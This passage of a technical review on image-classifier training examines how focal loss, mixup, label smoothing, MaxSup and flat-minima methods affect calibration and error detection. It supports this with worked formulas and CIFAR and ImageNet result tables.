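With γ = 0, g is always 1 and the outputs equal the true probabilities. With two classes and γ = 3, a true probability of 0.90 gives an output of only about 0.65. The ideal network is underconfident whenever its MSP is above 0.5. It can be overconfident only at low MSPs, mainly with many classes and a small γ.

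With two classes, a higher true probability always gives a higher output despite this underconfidence, because q/g(q) increases with q. With three or more classes, the output also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The table applies the formula to ten classes with γ = 3.

| True probability of the predicted class | Ideal MSP, rest on one rival | Ideal MSP, rest spread over nine rivals |
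|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.528 | 0.408 |
| 0.70 | 0.558 | 0.461 |
| 0.80 | 0.594 | 0.521 |
| 0.90 | 0.647 | 0.601 |
| 0.99 | 0.780 | 0.775 |

A prediction with a 60% chance of being right and one competing class gets an MSP of 0.528, while one with an 80% chance and nine unlikely competing classes gets 0.521. A selective classifier would accept the first before the second, although the first is twice as likely to be wrong. The same reversal can occur with only three classes: true probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 give an MSP of 0.53, while 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 give 0.49.

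So, unlike label smoothing, focal loss can damage the ranking even with a perfect fit. But it mostly reorders uncertain predictions. In the last row, the prediction with nine rivals ranks equal to a one-rival prediction whose true probability is 0.989, so among the most confident predictions, only those with almost equal true probabilities swap order. The effect on AUROC should be small on a dataset like CIFAR-10, where most predictions are confident.

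### Real networks and the ideal output

Charoenphakdee and colleagues turned the fourth step into a correction that divides each output q by g(q) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This turns the 0.49 in the three-class example back into 0.70. The correction never changes the predicted class and needs no tuning. In an artificial problem with three classes and known probabilities, it recovered those probabilities almost exactly from small networks trained with focal loss, while the estimates from temperature scaling remained far from them.

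On photographs, the correction's effect depended on the dataset. The paper tested ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a larger set of photographed house numbers. The correction greatly improved the ECE on SVHN but worsened it for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that a large network trained on limited data overfits its one-hot labels and becomes overconfident, so it never gets close to the ideal output. The underconfidence built into focal loss helps offset this overconfidence, and the correction removes it.

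The best values of γ fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for the 8-layer network, 1 for the 20-layer network and 2 for the 110-layer network. It rose to 3 when the 110-layer network had only a tenth of the training data. In further experiments, cross-entropy gave better results than focal loss on most of 30 datasets, so the good calibration that Mukhoti and colleagues found depends partly on using large networks on small image sets.

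This also matters for the ranking. Nearly all measurements of how focal loss affects error detection come from large networks on CIFAR. Their outputs are far from the ideal, so the swaps in the table may rarely occur there. A small network trained on plenty of ambiguous data would come closer to the ideal, and focal loss might then do more harm than the CIFAR results suggest. This prediction comes from the formula, and the experiments with the correction do not test it because they focus on the quality of the probabilities and do not measure error detection.

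The correction might also improve error detection. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a recalibration that can reorder the inputs may reduce the ranking error even if the classifier itself gets no better. This correction can reorder them when there are three or more classes. It would undo the swaps for a network near the ideal output, but there is less reason to expect a gain for an overfitted CIFAR network.

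### The gradient factor

Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss rescales the cross-entropy gradient by the same function g. Both losses depend on the logits only through p, the probability of the true class. The derivative with respect to p is −1/p for cross-entropy and −g(p)/p for focal loss, so focal loss's gradient on every logit is g(p) times the cross-entropy gradient.

The next table gives the gradient on the max logit for four training examples with γ = 3. A negative gradient pushes the logit up.

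| Prediction | Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy gradient | Factor g(p) | Focal-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, MSP 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.500 | 0.385 | −0.192 |
| Right, MSP 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.000004 | −0.00000004 |
| Wrong, MSP 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 1.130 | 0.565 |
| Wrong, MSP 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.106 | 1.095 |

Label smoothing can reverse the direction of the cross-entropy gradient, as it does for a right prediction at an MSP of 0.99. Focal loss multiplies that gradient by a positive number, so its direction never changes. Training keeps raising the MSP of right predictions, though extremely slowly once they are confident, and keeps lowering the MSP of wrong ones.

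For a right prediction at an MSP of 0.99, focal loss reduces cross-entropy's upward push on the max logit by 0.01, about a tenth of the reduction from label smoothing. For a wrong prediction at 0.99, it adds a downward push of 0.105, and label smoothing adds nothing comparable. Both changes lower the max logit, but they lower it more for the wrong prediction, which should help rank errors below correct predictions. At an MSP of 0.50, focal loss lowers the max logit more for the right prediction, which loses 0.308 of upward push, while the wrong one gets only 0.065 of extra downward push.

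These opposing effects are compatible with the small and inconsistent changes in AUROC that Zhu and colleagues measured, but they do not explain them. Like the suppression gradient, the factor describes a single training step, and we cannot tell which effect is stronger without counting how many examples lie in each range.

### How mixup softens its labels

A mixup blend that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a label of 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0 for the other classes. For an image labelled cat, label smoothing with α = 0.3 and ten classes gives 0.73 for cat and 0.03 for each of the other nine classes, whatever the picture shows.

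The gradient on a logit is its probability minus its label, so we can compare the two kinds of soft label on the same cat-dog blend. Relative to a one-hot cat label, the mixup label adds 0.3 to the gradient on the cat logit, subtracts 0.3 from the gradient on the dog logit and does not change the others. The smoothed label adds 0.27 for cat and subtracts 0.03 for each other class. Both labels therefore push the max logit lower than the one-hot label would if the network predicts cat, and higher if it predicts dog. In the dog case, mixup's effect is ten times as large.

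This looks like the imbalance that Xia and colleagues blame for the harm from label smoothing, but the comparison is artificial. Their suppression gradient is the difference between two losses on the same input, and ordinary training never includes the blended input. Also, a network that answers "dog" for a picture containing 30% dog isn't making the kind of mistake that matters in use. Mixup therefore has no exact counterpart to the suppression gradient, and the argument applies only by analogy.

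With a perfect fit, mixup should do no harm. As the second image's share of a blend shrinks to zero, the label approaches the ordinary one, so a network that fitted every blend perfectly and could tell blends from ordinary photographs would approach the true class probabilities on the photographs. Under such a fit, label smoothing preserves the order, mixup preserves the probabilities as well, and only focal loss can change the order. The measured harm runs the opposite way, with label smoothing worst and focal loss mildest. Most of the damage must therefore come from imperfect fits.

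The average label is one possible explanation for mixup's effect. *On Mixup Regularization* showed that mixup amounts to shrinking all images and labels towards their averages, then adding zero-mean random noise. If the classes are equally common, the shrunken label is exactly a smoothed label, with α equal to the average share of the image that contributes less to the blend. That share is about 0.10 for a = 0.2 and 0.25 for a = 1.

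Mixup did less damage than label smoothing on all six CIFAR-10 networks in the 2022 experiments, even though it softened the labels more on average. Zhu and colleagues used a = 0.2 for mixup and a strength of only 0.05 for label smoothing. Average softness therefore doesn't determine the harm, and something about softening labels together with images must be less harmful than softening labels alone.

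### The pitfall in mixup's calibration

The best evidence concerns calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues had suggested combining mixup with temperature scaling. Wang, Li and colleagues tested the combination in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), using four ResNets, four image datasets and three values of a. Mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training in 29 of the 48 comparisons before scaling, but a higher ECE in 39 of them after scaling.

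In a typical case, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup with a = 0.1 lowered the raw ECE from 3.8% to 2.6%, but after scaling the ECE was 1.1% with mixup and 0.8% with ordinary training. CIFAR-100 was the main exception, since mixup with a = 0.1 still had the lower ECE after scaling for all four networks. Mixup's disadvantage after scaling was more common in the two larger networks than in the two smaller ones.

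Zhang et al. reach a more favourable conclusion in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proving that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models and that the benefit grows with model capacity. The two results need not conflict, because mixup can improve a network's raw probabilities and still reduce how much temperature scaling can improve them further.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested variants of mixup that separate its components. The table shows how each variant changed accuracy and the ECE after scaling, relative to ordinary training, in percentage points averaged over the four networks.

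| Variant | Images | Labels | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixup, a = 1 | Blended | Mixed | +0.13 | +0.10 | +3.55 |
| Labels only | Original | Mixed | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.50 |
| Shrinking only | Shrunk towards the average image | Shrunk towards the average label | +0.91 | +2.24 | −3.92 |
| Images only | Blended | One-hot | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.18 |
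| Same class only | Blended within a class | One-hot | −0.11 | −0.69 | −1.12 |

The variants with soft labels and no visible blend did by far the most damage. Those with one-hot labels did none on CIFAR, but were slightly worse than ordinary training on Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixup's softened labels make a network harder to recalibrate. But full mixup also has soft labels, and it did much less damage than mixing the labels alone. This is probably because the blend is visible in the image, so the network can learn to be less confident only on images that look mixed. When the original image is paired with a soft label, the network can only become less confident in general.

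This would also explain why mixup harms error detection less than label smoothing does. But the experiments measure calibration after scaling, not ranking. Measuring the AUROC of the same five variants would show whether the soft labels also harm the ranking.

Noh, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *RankMixup* that mixup's labels may not represent the actual distribution of the blended images. For example, when a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, "dog" is not necessarily the right label 30% of the time. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) adds that blends look so unlike real photographs that what a network learns about confidence from them transfers poorly. If so, the network's uncertainty about a real photograph may depend more on how much the photograph resembles a blend than on how likely the network is to be wrong.

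### Where the removed label weight goes

A soft label moves some weight from the true class to one or more other classes. In *OpenMix*, Zhu and colleagues compared two places to put that weight. They blended training images with unrelated photographs that belong to none of the classes. In one version, they spread the unrelated photograph's share of the label evenly over all the ordinary classes, as in label smoothing. In the other, they gave it to a single extra class, which they ignored when testing the network. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

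| Data and network | Ordinary training | Weight spread over all classes | Weight on one extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 87.13 | 92.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 90.71 | 94.81 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 87.76 | 93.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 82.51 | 85.83 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 86.24 | 89.06 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 84.09 | 87.45 |

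Both versions use soft labels and blended images, but one lowered the AUROC of all six networks and the other raised it, so soft labels alone are not enough to cause the harm. Zhu and colleagues argue that spreading weight over all classes packs the network's representations of each class tightly together, which makes errors hard to tell from right predictions. To support this, they measured the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance between them. Training unrelated photographs towards an even spread lowered the ratio, and using the extra class raised it.

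Mixup falls between the two versions because it puts the weight on one class, but that class is a real competitor. *OpenMix* compares the ratio for seven methods but not for ordinary mixup, so it does not settle which version mixup resembles more. The evenly spread version also does a different kind of damage from label smoothing on its own. It raised the FPR95 of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 62%, whereas label smoothing barely changes that figure.

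### The max logit and post-hoc repair

Post-hoc logit normalisation works on label-smoothed networks because wrong predictions have higher max logits than right ones with the same MSP. Its success after mixup would depend on whether mixup produces the same difference in max logits.

A smoothed label gives every wrong class a little probability, which limits how far the max logit can exceed any other logit. A mixup label limits only the gap to the second class in the blend. For the 70% cat, the ideal gap between the cat and dog logits is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while the gaps to the other eight classes have no limit. If the network gives each of those eight a probability of about 0.0001, the max logit is about 7.2 after the logits are shifted to average zero. A prediction with the same MSP of 0.7 and the rest spread evenly over nine classes has a max logit of only about 2.7. With p = 5,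 the normalised score is 0.92 for the cat-dog prediction and 1.00 for the evenly spread one.

Normalisation would therefore lower the confidence scores of predictions that look like a blend of two classes. This would help if errors on real photographs tend to look like blends, while correct but underconfident predictions spread their remaining probability over many classes. The averaging effect could produce such a spread, since the second image in a blend can come from any class. Normalisation would help little if right and wrong predictions look equally like blends, and it would make the ranking worse if the right ones look more like blends. A plot of the max logit against the MSP, like the one Xia and colleagues made for label smoothing, would show which case holds.

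For focal loss, the ideal outputs give a clearer indication of how normalisation affects the ranking. Among predictions with the same MSP, one whose remaining probability is spread over many classes is more likely to be right than one whose remaining probability is mostly on a single class, and normalisation gives the first a higher score. Normalisation should therefore improve the ranking of an ideal focal-loss network. This is weaker evidence for CIFAR networks, which are far from ideal.

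### Combined methods and missing tests

Engineers often use these methods together, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained networks with both focal loss and label smoothing at 0.1. The raw ECE rose sharply as γ increased, presumably because both methods lower confidence. Their correction for focal loss removed most of this dependence on γ, but they did not test whether the combination makes errors harder to detect.

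Xia and colleagues left mixup and CutMix out of their training runs because both alter the labels and would have interfered with the comparison. They call mixup's effect on selective classification an important subject for future work. The controlled evidence on mixup alone comes mainly from Zhu and colleagues, who used mild settings. There appear to be no published tests of error detection with CutMix alone, with mixup and label smoothing separately and together, or with logit normalisation on networks trained only with mixup, though a paper on another subject could easily contain such a result.

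*OpenMix* also tried using CutMix to combine training images with unrelated photographs, with the extra class. The AUROC was higher than with ordinary training in all six cases and within 1.4 points of the mixup version, so pasting image pieces together is not harmful in itself. This provides little evidence about ordinary CutMix, whose labels divide the weight between two real classes.

A fair comparison of mixup and label smoothing would match the average softness of the labels. Mixup with a = 0.2 and label smoothing with α = 0.1 remove about the same weight from the true class on average. Comparing networks trained with each, with both and with neither would therefore show how much of the effect depends on the amount of softening and how much on its form. Scoring all four networks with both the MSP and normalised logits would also show whether normalising the logits repairs error detection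 under mixup too.

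## Changing the training so that the harm does not arise

An engineer who trains a classifier from scratch can try to prevent a poor ranking instead of repairing it afterwards. The simplest way is to train with ordinary cross-entropy, without label smoothing, but this gives up label smoothing's gains in accuracy and calibration. Several newer training methods offer similar gains, and some also make errors easier to detect.

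### Flat minima

Training adjusts a network's weights until they are near a minimum of the loss, where no small change to them can lower it. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. For example, suppose shifting a weight by w from the minimum raises the loss by 50w² in one network and by 0.5w² in another. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first network, whose minimum is sharper, and by 0.005 in the second.

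In 2022, Zhu and colleagues proposed that flat minima should help error detection. A change in the weights makes a right prediction wrong only if the true class loses its lead over the other classes. If predictions at a flat minimum stay right despite such changes, the true class probably has a large lead, so the researchers expected a wider confidence gap between right and wrong predictions. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that flat minima make a network rely less on accidental associations, such as a background that often appears with the wrong class. A misclassified image would then tend to lie near the boundary between classes and get low confidence.

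The argument about leads is incomplete, because a flat minimum might make wrong predictions just as stable as right ones. The case for flat minima therefore rests on experiments, which used two methods:

- **Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** computes the gradient, moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. This favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss.
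- **Stochastic weight averaging (SWA)** keeps a running average of the weights from different moments late in training. If the average θ̄ already covers n sets of weights, a new set θ changes it to (nθ̄ + θ)/(n + 1). The individual sets tend to lie towards the edges of a region of low loss, and their average lies nearer the middle.

Zhu and colleagues also combined the two. The table shows their results for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, with AURC in thousandths and the other figures in per cent.

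| Training | AUROC | AURC | FPR95 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy baseline | 90.76 | 9.94 | 45.01 | 4.14 |
| SAM | 93.73 | 5.31 | 39.44 | 1.86 |
| SWA | 93.69 | 6.38 | 39.36 | 1.33 |
| SAM and SWA | 93.76 | 5.57 | 39.50 | 0.50 |

Calibration and ranking can therefore improve together. Across four networks and both CIFAR sets, combining the two methods raised the AUROC by 1.3 to 3.0 points and lowered the ECE every time. Either method alone brought nearly all of the gain in AUROC, and combining them mainly improved calibration. But ranking can also improve while calibration gets worse. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, SWA raised the AUROC from 87.8% to 89.2% and the ECE from 7.2% to 7.6%.

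Higher accuracy does not explain the better ranking. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the ResNet110 experiment for their 2024 study, the combination raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 94.3% to 94.4%, but it raised AUROC from 90.1% to 94.1%. Their confidence histograms show that confidence fell for wrong predictions and stayed high for correct ones.

The combination also raised ResNet110's average AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, from 79.5% to 84.7%. The gain was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, at 0.4 points for ResNet-18 and 1.5 for ResNet-50, but accuracy also rose, by 1.5 and 2.5 points respectively.

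In the 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on an upper bound for the loss on new images. The bound is the sum of the training loss, the average rise in that loss when the weights change at random, and a term that shrinks as the training set grows. A flat minimum keeps the second term small. They infer that it brings the network closer to an ideal classifier, whose MSP would be the best possible score by Chow's rule. This is weak support, because the loss may not fall when its upper bound does, and even a lower average loss does not guarantee a better ranking.

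All these networks learned from one-hot labels, so the results do not show that flat minima protect a network from the harm label smoothing does. Xia and colleagues trained their vision transformer, ViT-S-16, with SAM because it needed SAM to reach decent accuracy without heavy augmentation. Label smoothing still harmed its selective classification. SAM may have reduced the harm, but to know that, we would need to compare this model with label-smoothed transformers trained without SAM.

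On CIFAR-10, an engineer could replace label smoothing with the flat-minima combination without losing accuracy. In the 2024 study, the combination was more accurate than label smoothing on ResNet110 (94.4% versus 93.9%), WideResNet (96.6% versus 95.9%) and DenseNet (95.1% versus 94.6%).

### When the ranking gets worse late in training

Even with cross-entropy, the ranking can get worse if training continues too long. When Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell in the last phases while test accuracy kept rising. They call this "reliable overfitting" and report that it also occurs with other networks and datasets.

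Part of the fall in AUROC could come from the rise in accuracy, because correcting low-confidence errors lowers the AUROC even if no confidence score changes. But with flat-minima training, the AUROC improved until the end and the final accuracy was also higher, so accuracy can rise without lowering the AUROC.

Stopping early would preserve the higher AUROC, but the network is much less accurate at that stage. Engineers often save several versions of a network during training and keep the most accurate one, which would hide the drop in AUROC. Comparing the versions by AURC on held-out images would account for both accuracy and ranking.

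### MaxSup

Another approach keeps the penalty that label smoothing puts on large logits but applies it to a different logit. *MaxSup*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, starts by separating label smoothing's loss into cross-entropy and a penalty:

1. The smoothed label is 1 − α times the one-hot label plus α times the uniform distribution. The loss is therefore (1 − α)C + αU, where C is the cross-entropy with the one-hot label and U is the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution.
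2. This equals C + α(U − C), so the penalty is α(U − C).
3. Let S = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Since ln pₖ = zₖ − S, it follows that C = S − z_true and U = S − z̄, where z̄ is the average logit.
4. Subtracting cancels S, which leaves a penalty of α(z_true − z̄).

MaxSup, short for Max Suppression, replaces the true class's logit with the max logit:

MaxSup loss = cross-entropy + α(z_max − z̄)

When a prediction is right, the true class has the largest logit, so label smoothing and MaxSup give the same loss. When it is wrong, their penalties have opposite effects on the gap between the predicted and true classes' logits. Suppose four classes have logits 5, 3, 1 and −1, and the true class has the logit 3. The average is 2, so label smoothing's penalty is α(3 − 2) = α, and training can reduce it by lowering the true class's logit, which is already too low. MaxSup's penalty is α(5 − 2) = 3α, and training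 can reduce it by lowering the logit of the wrongly predicted class.

With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, MaxSup adds 0.0999 to the gradient on the largest logit whether the prediction is right or wrong. This removes the imbalance in the suppression gradient that Xia and colleagues blame for label smoothing's harm.

The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, trained here without mixup or CutMix.

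| Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.09 | 69.54 | 69.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.41 | 76.91 | 77.69 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.96 | 77.37 | 78.18 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.40 | 71.61 | 72.08 |
| DeiT-Small | 74.39 | 76.08 | 76.49 |

MaxSup beat label smoothing by 0.4 to 0.8 points on ImageNet and by 0.2 to 0.8 points with four networks on CIFAR-100. It also produced looser clusters in the last hidden layer than label smoothing did. For ResNet-50, the average distance between validation images of the same class was 0.33 with cross-entropy, 0.25 with label smoothing and 0.30 with MaxSup.

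*MaxSup* attributes the lower accuracy of label smoothing to the part of the penalty that compares the true class with classes that have larger logits. This part exists only when the prediction is wrong. Training DeiT-Small with only this part of the penalty gave 73.6% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for cross-entropy in the same experiment. But removing it from label smoothing raised accuracy only from 75.91% to 75.98%, which is less than the usual variation between runs. This part therefore seems to have little effect on the accuracy of ordinary label smoothing, though it could still affect the ranking.

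The paper gives no AUROC, AURC or risk–coverage curve for MaxSup. Its closest result concerns calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the ECE was 26.0% with cross-entropy, 15.8% with label smoothing and 14.5% with MaxSup. Label smoothing can improve calibration while making errors harder to detect, so this result is weak evidence that MaxSup helps with error detection.

The two main explanations of the harm from label smoothing lead to different predictions for MaxSup. If uneven suppression is the main cause, MaxSup should detect errors better than label smoothing. If the confidence ceiling is the main cause, MaxSup should help little on CIFAR-10, because large networks eventually classify nearly all of its training images correctly, and the two losses are identical on those images. Measuring the AUROC of MaxSup networks on CIFAR-10 would test both MaxSup and the two explanations.

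MaxSup's expected loss is lowest when the MSP is P − α + α/K, where P is the true probability of the most likely class and exceeds that of every other class by at least α. This preserves the differences between such predictions, whereas label smoothing multiplies them by 1 − α. But when P is close to 1, MaxSup compresses the log-odds almost as much as label smoothing does. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the ideal outputs for true probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ in log-odds by 0.10 under MaxSup, 0.09 under label smoothing and 2.31 under one-hot labels. Small fitting errors could therefore still reorder the most confident predictions.

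Even with a perfect fit, MaxSup can change the ranking of uncertain predictions by MSP, which label smoothing cannot do. If two classes each have a true probability of 0.50, the ideal output for each is 0.45, so the MSP is 0.45. If an image's most likely class has a true probability of 0.54 and no other class comes close, the MSP is only 0.44. The second prediction ranks lower although it is more likely to be right. The effect is small and matters little to a user who accepts only confident predictions.

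### Negative label smoothing

Negative label smoothing reverses the suppression by making α negative. With α = −0.1 and 1,000 classes, the true class gets a target of 1.0999 and every other class gets −0.0001. Training then pushes up the true class's logit more strongly than cross-entropy does. This raises the max logit when the prediction is right and reduces the wrong class's lead when it is wrong. Both changes should help the ranking if the gradient explanation is correct.

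No probabilities can match these targets, so the loss has no minimum. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by d. When d is large, the cross-entropy is almost zero, but the added term is about −0.1d. The loss is therefore about −1 at d = 10, −2 at d = 20 and −10 at d = 100, and it keeps falling as d grows.

Very large logits also destroy the ranking in practice. If the largest logit exceeds 999 equal other logits by about 24, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the MSP to exactly 1, and predictions with the same score cannot be ranked. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, or a shorter training run can keep the logits finite, but the outcome then depends heavily on those settings. Negative label smoothing also encourages the overconfidence that label smoothing was meant to reduce, so it is a poor choice for anyone who needs calibrated probabilities.

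### RegMixup and OpenMix

The remedies for mixup change what the network learns from blended photographs. RegMixup also trains on unblended photographs with one-hot labels, which encourages high confidence on them. It improved the AURC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 but let more errors past a lenient threshold.

OpenMix, which uses unrelated photographs and an extra class, has more consistent results. Zhu and colleagues (2024) compare it with the flat-minima combination of SAM and SWA. Each cell below lists the baseline, OpenMix, and SAM with SWA, in that order. AURC is in thousandths, and the NAURC values are derived from the study's other figures.

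| Data and network | AURC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 9.5 / 6.3 / 5.3 | 0.14 / 0.10 / 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.8 / 2.3 / 2.3 | 0.10 / 0.07 / 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.7 / 4.7 / 4.1 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 89.1 / 73.8 / 67.1 | 0.22 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 46.8 / 39.6 / 37.0 | 0.16 / 0.15 / 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66.1 / 53.8 / 53.2 | 0.18 / 0.16 / 0.15 |

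OpenMix and the flat-minima combination both lowered the AURC in every row, but in different ways. OpenMix raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points, and on DenseNet with CIFAR-10 its whole benefit came from making fewer errors. The flat-minima combination was slightly less accurate than OpenMix but ranked its predictions better. The same research group developed both methods and ran these comparisons, so independent replication would be valuable.

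Another method trains the network to be more confident about images it has classified correctly more often during training. In the 2022 experiments, this raised ResNet110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 92.9%. The increase was about two thirds of the gain from flat minima.

### Recipes judged on errors and unfamiliar images together

A deployed classifier also receives images from classes it has never seen, and a training method that helps detect these may not help detect ordinary errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and another with CutMix. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its AURC was worse. Since it made fewer errors, it must have ranked its predictions worse. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, but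 the result resembles the pattern Zhu and colleagues found for mixup on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues judge such cases using two scores with separate thresholds. The classifier uses one score to decide whether the image belongs to a familiar class, and then the other to decide whether to trust its prediction. One of their measures, DS-F1, combines the share of accepted images that the classifier labels correctly and the share of all familiar images that it both accepts and labels correctly. The cross-entropy network did better than the CutMix network on this measure and on a version of AURC that uses both scores.

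DS-F1 is the best result over all pairs of thresholds on the evaluation images. This makes it somewhat optimistic, because an operator has to choose the thresholds beforehand. A better joint result can also come entirely from better recognition of unfamiliar images, with no improvement in detecting the network's own errors.

Li and colleagues also introduce SURE+, a training recipe that builds on an earlier one called SURE and on recent work on both tasks. They report that it makes classifiers considerably more reliable when the test contains familiar and unfamiliar images. This suggests that engineers need not choose between the two tasks, but because SURE+ combines several parts, its overall results don't show how much each part contributes to error detection.

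### The cost of retraining

MaxSup adds almost no training time. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one pass through the data took 3 minutes 51 seconds with either MaxSup or cross-entropy, so a full run of 200 passes takes about 13 hours on the same hardware. SWA also adds little computation because it only has to maintain an average, but SAM roughly doubles the computation because it computes two gradients per step.

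Zhu and colleagues reduced the computation their combination needs by starting from a cross-entropy network after 120 of its 200 passes. If each of the remaining 80 passes takes twice as much computation as usual, the whole run takes as much as 280 ordinary passes, or 40% more than the usual 200. Once trained, the network makes predictions as quickly as any other of its size. OpenMix also requires the engineer to collect a set of unrelated photographs.

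Post-hoc logit normalisation needs no training and often fewer than 500 labelled images. It is the obvious first choice for someone who has downloaded a label-smoothed classifier, and it also works on networks trained with SAM, such as Xia and colleagues' vision transformer. Retraining makes more sense when the engineer was going to train a network anyway, or when there are only two classes and normalisation cannot change the ranking. Flat-minima training can also improve networks trained without label smoothing, most of which gain little from normalisation.
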